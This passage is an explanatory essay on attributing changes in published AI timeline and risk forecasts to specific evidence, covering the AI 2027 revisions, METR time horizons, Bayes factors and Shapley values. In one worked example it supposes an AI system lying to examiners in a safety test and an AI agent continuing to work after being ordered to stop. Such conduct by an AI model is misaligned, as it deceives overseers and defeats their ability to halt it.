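# Making changes in published AI risk estimates attributable to specific evidence

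## What is published, and how its changes are misread

Research groups, expert panels, AI companies and individual scientists publish forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a given kind of work, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters revise these estimates often, sometimes every few months, and newspapers and governments follow the changes. A revision is the difference between two successive published estimates of the same quantity by the same source, and it can have different causes. The forecaster may have seen new evidence, corrected a mistake, rebuilt a mathematical model or redefined the thing forecast. An attribution is an account of which causes produced the revision and how much each contributed, and making one requires more information than the two estimates.

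### Dates, probabilities and risk levels

The fullest kind of estimate is a probability distribution over arrival dates. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, gave one in December 2025 in the post that introduced the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Lifland put a 10% chance on AI fully automating the coding work of a leading AI project by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 (the median) and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

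In a lopsided distribution like this, the median and the most likely year (the mode) differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster also thinks it 80% likely that the event will not happen in 2027, which is hard to guess from a headline that mentions that year.

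A published estimate of AI risk is usually a single probability. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to a summary of The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. Such a figure means little unless the event and the deadline are stated, and changing either will change the figure.

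AI developers often rate the risk from a new model in words, such as "low" or "moderate", instead of numbers. A risk can double and still be rated "low", or move into a new category after a trivial change. Verbal forecasts of dates have a similar weakness. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the AI company Anthropic's prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Some of the company's phrases, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but the company had not made the number clear, so if the date passes without AGI, outsiders will not know how wrong the forecast was.

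Some forecasts are based on a quantitative model, a set of equations that turns numerical inputs, called parameters, into a date. The model output is that date before anyone adjusts it. Forecasters rarely accept it as it is. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data. The later date is Lifland's overall forecast, which the forecasters call an "all-things-considered" view.

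Even "model output" can refer to more than one number. A modeller can draw many random combinations of parameter values, run the model on each and take the median of the resulting dates, or set every parameter to its median and run the model once. These procedures sometimes give significantly different dates, as the AI Futures Project noted in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

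A forecast can also depend on an assumption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) announced that their dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They thought this more informative than guessing at politics. They also admitted that they had been unclear before, because their supplementary material implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of them had been assuming there would be none. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 if nobody slows development, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. If the forecaster publishes 48% one quarter and 60% the next, readers see a rise of twelve points even though no new evidence caused it.

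### Time horizon and the Automated Coder

Many timing forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits, for each system, a curve of the chance of success against human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks. It does not mean that the system works alone for two hours (it typically finishes several times faster than a person), or that it can do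 any two-hour job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. The best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

The Automated Coder is a milestone that the AI Futures Project defined for its own forecasts. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches the milestone when a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software staff than stop using AI for coding. Because the definition depends on what a company would choose, no test score can settle whether AI has reached the milestone, and forecasters have to guess how the milestone relates to the data. In its December 2025 model, the group extrapolated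 METR's trend and estimated which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues later conceded that perhaps no finite horizon would. The group's April 2025 forecasts used a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, so the old and new dates are not quite comparable.

A forecast based on time horizons also inherits their imprecision. In a METR note (2026), one of the measure's main authors set out its limits. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note adds that the AI Futures model can put the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050 depending on one parameter, how sharply the growth of time horizons will itself speed up, and that there is little data to estimate it. *On the estimation and validity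 of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Part of a fast rise in time horizons may therefore come from an easy stretch of the scale, and a forecaster who revised because of it would then be responding partly to the scale itself.

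### Odds and Bayes factors

Probability theory has a standard rule for how a finding should change a belief. The probability before the finding is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is then one multiplication:

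posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 10% probability and then learns of a test result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

The same result would take someone who began at 50% up to 75%, and someone who began at 1% up to only about 3%. Their published revisions would be 25 points and 2 points, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. A revision also doesn't show what evidence led to it. A move from 10% to 25% implies a combined Bayes factor of 3, which could come from a single finding with a factor of 3 or from two independent findings with factors of 6 and ½, the second of which lowers the estimate.

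### The reports of January 2026

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at virtually every mental task. They had picked 2027 as the most likely year, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's best-known author, had a median of 2028 for AGI, which they take to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median of Eli Lifland, another author, was 2031. They added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to explain this, but the distinction remained unclear even to them. In an interview the following August, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said of the scenario's dates that "we could debate about whether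 that means the median or the mode".

At the end of December 2025 the group released its rebuilt model, which gave later dates for automated coding. Newspapers covered it within days. The Guardian said Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline, with autonomous coding now expected in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and superintelligence in 2034. The Irish Examiner reprinted the article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* put the delay at about three years.

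The authors replied that month. They wrote that several articles had wrongly implied they were once confident of 2027. They also said that several had compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure, either the new model's output with median parameters or, in the Washington Post, Kokotajlo's new median. They added that four newspapers had mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's parameters by default. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

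The length of the delay depends on which two numbers are compared. The table treats a year given alone as the middle of that year, as the authors do.

| What is compared | April 2025 | After the new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year for automated coding, against the date in the Guardian's article | 2027 | early 2030s | 3 years or more |
| Model output for the superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 | 2032 | 4 to 5 years |
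| Lifland's overall median for automated coding (superhuman coder, then Automated Coder) | 2030 | mid-2032 | about 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's overall median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's overall median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |

Every row shows a change in the same direction, and the Independent's figure of three years is well within their range. The newspapers had the direction right and the size roughly right, though their method could easily have got both wrong. Their account of the cause was much worse. In the December post, the group attributed the longer timeline mainly to changes in how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and said these changes had moved its views more than new evidence had. Little of this reached the public. The Guardian presented the revision alongside experts' remarks on AI's uneven performance and the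 inertia of the real world. The Independent presented a social media remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario as Kokotajlo's explanation of the revision. The group's own list of past statements dates that remark to November 2025, before it had released the new model. eWeek went further in its headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026).

So a newspaper reader would have concluded that AI had slowed down, when most of the change came from some forecasters improving their equations. These call for different responses, because a slowdown gives everyone more time, while a corrected model only shows that the earlier date was less trustworthy than it looked, and perhaps that the new one is too. The distinction matters to people with power to act on it, since Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Critics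 who had objected that the original model overrated the help AI was already giving to AI researchers could also have cited the December post as a substantial concession. The coverage instead quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus calling the scenario "science fiction mumbo jumbo", a complaint that the revision neither supports nor refutes.

The forecast dates soon became earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the authors listed their reasons, but a reader still asked in a comment which disagreements explained the gap between the two forecasters, and how large each one was. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.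 Someone who read only the headlines would have seen the date move from 2027 to the 2030s and back within a year, with little to show that the milestone had changed, or that one move came from a rebuilt model and another from new evidence.

The authors did name the largest single cause of the November revision, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published version of that assessment includes METR's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

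## What it means for evidence to have caused a revision

A cause contributed a given amount to a revision if the new number would have differed by that amount without it, with everything else the same. For example, if a benchmark result brought a forecast forward by three years, the publisher would have given a date three years later without that result.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Hume gave the first explicit definition of a cause along these lines in 1748 but never developed it. The best-known theory came from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". Lewis first had in mind events that either happen or don't. He later extended the theory to chances, so that turning up a dial that makes a bomb likelier to explode is a cause of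 the explosion, even if the bomb might have gone off anyway. This version suits published estimates because they can change by a little or a lot.

Only something that changed between the two publication dates can have caused a revision. A fact that the forecaster knew and used both times may be the most important input to the forecast and still explain none of the revision.

The phrase "with all else as it was" means that removing a piece of evidence leaves the AI system's capabilities and the other evidence unchanged. Suppose a new system gets a long time horizon from METR and a high mark on a separate coding exam, and a forecaster revises an estimate because of both. Without METR's measurement, the system would be just as capable and its exam mark would still be high. Lewis ruled out the alternative reasoning, which philosophers call backtracking. It would hold that if METR had not measured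 a long horizon, the system must have been weak, so its exam mark would have been low too and the forecaster would not have revised the estimate at all. METR's measurement would then get credit for the whole revision. Someone could credit the system's release with the whole revision, but that is a separate claim from one about METR's measurement.

### Justification, sensitivity and disagreement

The reasons that best support a new estimate need not be the ones that produced it. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* retells a case from Keith Lehrer in which a lawyer believes that a client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that does show the client's innocence, but it would never have overcome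 the lawyer's suspicions without the cards. Philosophers dispute whether the lawyer's belief is justified, but not that the cards caused it. Similarly, a forecaster could move a date because of a startling product demonstration and then cite three solid papers in the announcement.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes one account of the basing relation, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person would be disposed to revise the belief on losing the reason. Forecasters can apply this by asking whether they would return to their old estimate if a finding were withdrawn. A "no" doesn't show that the finding didn't cause the revision, because a belief can outlast the reason that caused it. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have forgotten how they learned it. Similarly, a finding can cause a revision in March and no longer be needed to support it by June,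 because later evidence supports the same number.

Attribution also differs from sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller varies an input to see how far the output moves. The AI Futures model's date for the Automated Coder is very sensitive to one parameter, but if nobody changed that parameter between two editions, it contributed nothing to the revision. A parameter with little effect on the output can account for an entire revision if it was the only thing the modeller changed.

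Explaining why two people disagree about a risk does not explain why either of them changed their estimate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 10% and another puts it at 40%, because they disagree about whether governments will step in. A new test result then leads them to raise their estimates to 15% and 45%. Their views about governments explain the 30-point gap between them, but not the five-point increase in each estimate.

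### The kinds of cause

A hypothetical group publishes its median date for some milestone, and sometimes the chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. Its last median was 2034.

| Kind of cause | Invented example |
|---|---|
| New data | A new AI system completes much longer tasks than the group expected, and the median moves to 2032. |
| A re-judged parameter | With no new measurements, the group decides that it had guessed too low a figure for how much AI speeds up research. The median moves to 2033. |
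| A changed model structure | The group adds an equation for shortages of computer chips, and the median moves to 2036. |
| A corrected error | A reader notices that a spreadsheet counts one year's growth twice. The median moves to 2035. |
| A changed definition or condition | The milestone was "AI does all the coding" and is now "AI does nine-tenths of it". The median moves to 2031. |
| A changed set of forecasters | The five members say 2029, 2030, 2034, 2040 and 2045. The two with the earliest dates leave, and the median of the rest is 2040. |
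| Other people's opinions | The members learn that an expert they respect expects the milestone in 2028, and they move to 2032. |
| The passage of time | The group gives the milestone a 10% chance in each year that it has not yet arrived. At the start of 2027 the chance of its arriving by the end of 2030 is 34%. A year later, with no milestone, it is 27%. |

Only a revision based on new data clearly reflects something learned about AI. Correcting an error shows that the old number was already wrong when it was published. Changing a definition arguably doesn't revise the estimate, because the old and new numbers measure different things, but readers will compare them anyway, so the publisher has to explain the difference.

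One cause of a revision can also act through another. If a measurement leads a forecaster to revise a parameter, and the new parameter changes the forecast date, listing the measurement and the parameter as separate contributions would count one cause twice. Relying on other people's opinions can also lead to double counting. An expert's date may reflect evidence that the forecaster has never seen, which is a good reason to revise, or it may reflect a benchmark result that the forecaster has already taken into account.

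### Two findings, either of which would have sufficed

Suppose a forecaster has decided to raise a risk estimate from 10% to 20% if an AI system passes either of two tests of dangerous abilities, and a system passes both on the same day. If it had passed only one, the estimate would still have risen to 20%. By the counterfactual definition, each pass therefore contributed nothing, although together they contributed ten percentage points. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination. Lewis thought such cases were a poor test of any theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

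Suppose a forecaster raised an estimate from 10% to 20% after a system passed two tests, and either pass would have been enough. Removing one pass leaves the estimate at 20%, so a publisher who assessed each pass separately would show readers a ten-point rise with two causes worth zero each. The publisher should instead apply the definition to the two passes together, since the estimate would have stayed at 10% if the system had passed neither test. The opposite problem arises if the forecaster had resolved to move only when a system passed both tests. Removing either pass then removes the whole rise, so the separate contributions add up to twenty points. Dividing the ten points between the tests requires another rule, such as averaging each test's contribution over the orders in which the results could have come in.

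If the passes come a week apart, it seems much clearer that the first caused the revision. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later without her throw. Cases like this gave Lewis more trouble than any others. Forecasters can partly address the problem by logging the estimate after every finding rather than only at quarterly updates. The log would show that the estimate had already reached 20% when the second pass came in, so readers could see that the first pass moved it, even though the end-of-quarter figure would have been the same without that pass.

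### A finding that the forecaster expected

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a model that estimates the current growth of the US economy and updates the estimate as official statistics come out. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2016), a post on the bank's blog, sets out the method. Before each release the model produces a forecast of the figure, and the effect of the release on the growth estimate is

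impact = weight × (actual figure − forecast figure)

For March 2016, the forecast was 184,600 new jobs and the actual figure was 215,000. The surprise of 30,400 jobs raised the growth estimate by 0.003 percentage points. If the actual figure had matched the forecast, it would not have changed the estimate, however much employment matters to the economy.

Forecasts of AI risk should work the same way, though human forecasters often get this wrong. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If the model does turn out to be scary smart, the estimate rises by 8 points, and if not, it falls by 32. The rise is four times as likely as the fall and a quarter of the size, so the expected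 change is zero even though the direction is easy to guess. An expected finding should leave the estimate unchanged only if the forecaster was already certain of it.

This shows that "without this finding" is ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody ran the test or that the test came out differently. If everyone foresaw a strong score, the estimate would be the same had nobody run the test, but very different had the score been weak. For explaining a revision, the sensible comparison is with what the forecaster expected, because the old estimate already reflected that expectation.

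### An event that failed to happen

Lewis came to accept that absences can be causes. For example, flowers can die because the gardener did not water them. But the Queen did not water them either, and few people would blame her. One explanation is that watering the flowers was the gardener's job. The criterion is simpler in forecasting. An event's failure to occur can change an estimate only if the forecaster thought the event had some chance of happening by then, and the more likely it had seemed, the larger the change.

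Suppose there is an 80% chance that a document is in a desk with eight drawers, and that it is equally likely to be in any of them. After *n* empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − *n*)/(10 − *n*) (Cut the Knot, *Diminishing Hopes*). That is 78% after one drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer is 1/(10 − *n*), which rises from 10% at the start to 33% after seven empty drawers. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, noted that people find it counterintuitive that one chance rises while the other falls.

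If the drawers are years and the document is an AI milestone, two publishers with identical beliefs could revise their estimates in opposite directions after a year without the milestone. One who reports the chance of the milestone within the original eight years would go from 80% down to 78%, while one who reports the chance for the coming year would go from 10% up to 11%.

The absence of reassuring evidence can also raise a risk estimate. In an example that Carlsmith took from Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign after one mile saying so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death starts at 8%. When no sign appears, the person knows there is a waterfall, and the risk rises to 10%.

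When a forecast changes because time has passed, the evidence is again that something did not appear. A forecaster who received no news during 2027 would still believe the 34% from the table at the end of the year, and would drop to 27% only on learning that the milestone had not arrived. Because that fall follows from the forecaster's existing beliefs, a publisher can calculate it in advance and subtract it from the total revision to find how much came from a change of mind.

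### New arguments about old facts

In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, the new theory of gravity, accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century, and physicists still took Einstein's result as powerful support for the theory. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to forbid this. Let *T* be the theory and *E* the old fact. Anyone who is certain of *E* gives it probability 1, whether or not *T* is true, so

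P(*T* given *E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E* given *T*) / P(*E*) = P(*T*) × 1 / 1 = P(*T*)

and the fact cannot raise the probability of the theory. Being nearly certain of *E* hardly helps, because the ratio is then nearly 1. This is the problem of old evidence.

Forecasters can change their minds without learning anything new about the world. For example, Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. Soon after publication, Carlsmith realised that he would expect to be far more worried than that if such machines existed, and concluded that 5% was too low.

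One reply to Glymour, which Colin Howson developed in the 1980s, is to ask how much *E* would raise the probability of *T* for someone who did not yet know *E*. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, accepts the general idea but finds the hypothetical beliefs hard to pin down. They are easy enough to specify for a run of coin tosses, since everyone knows what it was reasonable to believe before the coin landed. They are harder to specify for Mercury's drift, because scientists did not learn of it all at once. Glymour recounted that Le Verrier calculated the drift in the mid-nineteenth century, Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed it by a different method in 1912. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, adds that scientists ran further experiments because they knew of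 the drift, so removing that knowledge would mean inventing an alternative history of science.

That objection also limits the counterfactual definition of attribution. There is a fairly definite answer to what the forecast would be without METR's latest measurement, but there may be no answer to what it would be if METR had never measured time horizons, because forecasters built whole models around those measurements. The definition works best for recent findings that other work does not yet depend on.

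### Whether thinking harder counts as evidence

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answered yes. On this view, Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory implies the drift. Standard Bayesian theory rules out such a discovery because it assumes that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber found this assumption absurd, because not knowing the first prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He therefore let the statement "*T* implies *E*" have a probability below 1, and proved that a person with consistent beliefs can become more confident in *T* on learning that this statement is true, even if they were already certain of *E*. The proof shows only that such beliefs are possible, not when a discovery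 of this kind ought to raise anyone's confidence, or by how much. Later attempts to supply the missing conditions have also met objections.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argued that Mercury's orbit confirmed relativity, although the immediate cause of the increased confidence was almost certainly Einstein's discovery that the theory implied the orbit's drift. A drug might increase someone's confidence in relativity without being evidence for it. Howson also thought it bizarre that the implication, a purely mathematical truth, could confirm a theory about planets. He held that the proper calculation compares the probability of the drift under relativity with its probability under the rival theory, regardless of when astronomers first saw it. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) likewise denies that using already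 known facts as evidence was ever a real problem, but warns that people who fit a theory to such facts may overestimate how probable the theory makes them. Forecasters who rebuild a model after seeing the data run the same risk.

With his drug example, Howson concedes all that attribution needs, which is that the discovery caused the rise. Whether the discovery also counts as evidence is a question about justification. A new argument therefore belongs on the list of causes, but under a separate heading from new data. A reader who accepted the argument years ago has no reason to change their estimate when the forecaster accepts it too, whereas a new measurement may be new to both of them.

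### Named, sized and reproducible explanations

Explanations of revisions come in three grades. A named explanation lists the causes, for example, "We moved our date because of new test results and a correction to our model." A sized explanation also gives the amount each cause contributed, for example, "The results brought the date forward by eighteen months, and the correction pushed it back by six." A reproducible explanation lets an outsider recompute those amounts, which usually requires the old and new inputs, both versions of the model and the order in which the publisher made the changes. The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that changes to its model had moved its views more than new evidence had. That explanation falls between named and sized because it ranks the causes without giving amounts.

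The New York Fed's nowcast is a good example of an explanation that shows how much each piece of evidence changed an estimate. For each statistic, the bank published the forecast, the actual figure, the weight and the impact. Anyone can check that the impact equals the weight times the difference between the actual figure and the forecast, but checking the weights requires the model itself. The bank suspended the nowcast in 2021 because of the uncertainty around the pandemic, then relaunched it with a new model that still shows the impact of each release (New York Fed, 2023). Measuring the effect of the model change would require running the old and new models on the same data, because a list of data releases can't show it.

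The grades measure how much a reader can check, so a careful calculation is still reproducible even if the model is bad. They are also easier to reach for a model output than for an overall forecast, because anyone who has the model's files can restore an old value and see what date results. The amounts given for an overall forecast are usually the forecaster's own impression of how much each piece of evidence moved them, and people do not always know what changed their minds.

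## Dividing one revision among several causes

Most revisions have more than one cause, so a publisher who wants to estimate how much each one contributed needs a rule for dividing the total change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a particular disaster by 2040, and then learns of two findings. The first is that an AI system lied to its examiners in a safety test, which is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't (a Bayes factor of 3). The second is a company's report of an incident in which an AI agent kept working after being ordered to stop, which is twice as likely if the disaster is coming (a Bayes factor of 2).

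Suppose also that the findings are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the disaster was coming would learn nothing about the incident from the test. The forecaster can then multiply the two factors to get a combined factor of 6. This moves the odds from 1:9 to 6:9 and raises the probability by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%.

### Log-odds and percentage points

The number of points attributed to each finding depends on which one the forecaster considers first, even though the evidence and the final estimate are the same. If the forecaster considers the test first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 25%, and the incident then raises it to 40%, so each finding gets 15 points. If the incident comes first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 18.2%, and the test then raises it to 40%, so the incident gets 8.2 points and the test gets 21.8.

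This happens because the same Bayes factor adds more percentage points near the middle of the scale than near its ends. Here, whichever finding comes first moves the estimate closer to the middle, so the second adds more points than it would have alone.

The order makes no difference if the forecaster measures the revision in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Bayes' rule becomes

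new log-odds = old log-odds + log(3) + log(2)

In base-2 logarithms, each unit is one doubling of the odds. The incident contributes 1 doubling and the test 1.58, regardless of their order or the starting probability. The test therefore accounts for 61% of the revision and the incident for 39%.

The same log-odds figures also work for a forecaster who starts at 1% and one who starts at 50%, so they are a good way to report the strength of independent evidence. But few readers think in doublings of odds, and a median date has no odds to convert. The way a change in a date is divided among its causes also depends on the order in which they are applied. Suppose a simple model estimates the time to a milestone by multiplying the number of doublings still needed in AI's time horizon by the months each doubling takes. The inputs change from 12 doublings of 6 months each, or 72 months, to 9 doublings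 of 4 months each, or 36 months. If the modeller changes the number of doublings first, each change shortens the estimate by 18 months. If the doubling time changes first, it accounts for 24 months and the number of doublings for only 12.

### Findings that duplicate each other

When findings overlap, the share of a revision that each one gets depends on their order, even in log-odds. Suppose the laboratory that ran a safety test publishes the result, and a newspaper independently obtains and prints the same result. Either report alone would take the forecaster from 10% to 25%. After reading one, the forecaster learns nothing more about the disaster from the other, so the second report has a Bayes factor of 1. The first report therefore gets the whole revision, which is 15 percentage points, or 1.58 doublings of the odds.

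A forecaster who doesn't notice the overlap will multiply 3 by 3 and arrive at 50%. Each report will then get half the credit in log-odds, but the estimate will be wrong. The overlap is less obvious when two AI benchmarks share some of their tasks. If the second result has a factor of 3 on its own but only 1.5 once the forecaster knows the first, the estimate should rise to 33%, and the order again affects the shares on either scale.

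### Three rules for dividing the credit

The simplest rule is to change one thing at a time. The publisher starts from the old estimate, adds one cause, notes the effect, and returns to the old estimate before adding the next. This shows how much each cause would have changed the estimate on its own. A second rule is to remove one thing at a time. The publisher starts from the new estimate and takes away one cause while keeping the others. This rule directly follows the counterfactual definition of a contribution.

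The third rule gives each cause its Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over every order in which the causes could be introduced. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of players who cooperate in a game. For *n* causes there are *n*! possible orders, and

share of a cause = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of (estimate just after adding the cause − estimate just before)

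The safety test contributes 15 points in one order and 21.8 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 18.4. The incident contributes 15 and 8.2, so its Shapley value is 11.6.

The table applies all three rules to four cases. The third case is the forecaster described earlier, who goes from 10% to 20% only if an AI system passes both tests.

| Case | Total change | One changed at a time | One removed at a time | Shapley values |
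|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test and incident, independent | 30 points | 15 + 8.2 = 23.2 | 21.8 + 15 = 36.8 | 18.4 + 11.6 = 30 |
| Two reports of the same test | 15 points | 15 + 15 = 30 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 7.5 + 7.5 = 15 |
| Two passes, both needed | 10 points | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Number of doublings and doubling time | 36 months | 18 + 24 = 42 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 15 + 21 = 36 |

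Changing or removing each cause on its own gives shares that add up to the total revision if the causes don't interact, meaning that each has the same effect whichever others are present. Otherwise, the shares add up to the total only by coincidence. Shapley values always add up to the total, because they average each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could be made, and in each order the effects add up to the full difference between the old estimate and the new one.

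The same is true of a method with fewer steps, which introduces the causes one after another in a single order and leaves each in place. Ten causes need only ten steps, but the shares depend on the order, and a publisher who wants to play down a cause can choose a position that makes its share smaller. At the least, the publisher should state the order and report how much the largest share would change if the order were reversed.

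### Objections to the Shapley value

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, causes with identical effects get equal shares, a cause that never changes anything gets nothing, and shares are additive. Additivity means that if a publisher adds together two risks that cannot both happen, a finding's share of the change in the total is the sum of its shares of the changes in the two parts. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to this condition in the 1950s, arguing that people may bargain differently in a combined game than in two separate ones. That is a serious problem for a theory of bargaining, but hardly one for revisions, because dividing a revision among pieces of evidence involves no bargaining.

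A more serious objection to averaging the two orders is that the safety test would not have moved the estimate by 18.4 points in either one. It would have moved it by 15 or 21.8 points, depending on which finding came first. If the forecaster's log records the order, averaging in one that never happened seems perverse. The average makes more sense when the findings arrived together, or when the publisher wants shares that don't depend on which report happened to come out first.

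Shapley values also don't show how the causes combined. They assign equal shares to the two reports of one test, either of which would have been enough alone, and to the two passes, which were both needed. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the publisher also reports the effect of each cause alone and the effect of removing it.

The shares also depend on how the publisher lists the causes. Suppose the forecaster learns of the incident and reads both reports of the safety test. If the publisher counts the reports as one cause, the incident gets 11.6 points. If the publisher lists them separately, the incident comes after at least one report in two-thirds of the orders, and its share rises to 12.7 points. The incident gains about a point because a different finding is counted twice, even though the evidence about the incident is no stronger.

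Some causes cannot be introduced in every order. If a modeller adds an equation for chip shortages and then picks a value for a parameter in it, the parameter cannot be introduced before the equation. The publisher can leave out the impossible orders or treat the equation and its parameter as one cause, but either choice is a judgement that affects the share of the revision assigned to each cause.

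The division also depends on the scale used to measure the revision. In the first example, dividing the 30 points in proportion to log-odds gives nearly the same result as the Shapley values of 18.4 and 11.6, but the two methods don't always agree this closely. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% and then sees two independent findings that multiply the odds by 100 and 10. The stronger finding accounts for two-thirds of the revision in log-odds, but 73% of it in Shapley values measured in percentage points.

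Finally, Shapley values require an estimate for every combination of causes, so ten causes require 1,024 estimates. A computer can run a fast model that many times, but a person cannot report what they would have believed in 1,024 different states of knowledge. For an overall forecast with more than three or four causes, a full set of Shapley values would be mostly made up.

### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

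Dividing a revision is difficult when its causes interact, so it helps to have a model in which the effects of the causes simply add up. The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast is such a model, and its weekly reports are probably the fullest working example of a divided revision. It estimates current growth in US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) before the official figure comes out, about a month after the quarter ends.

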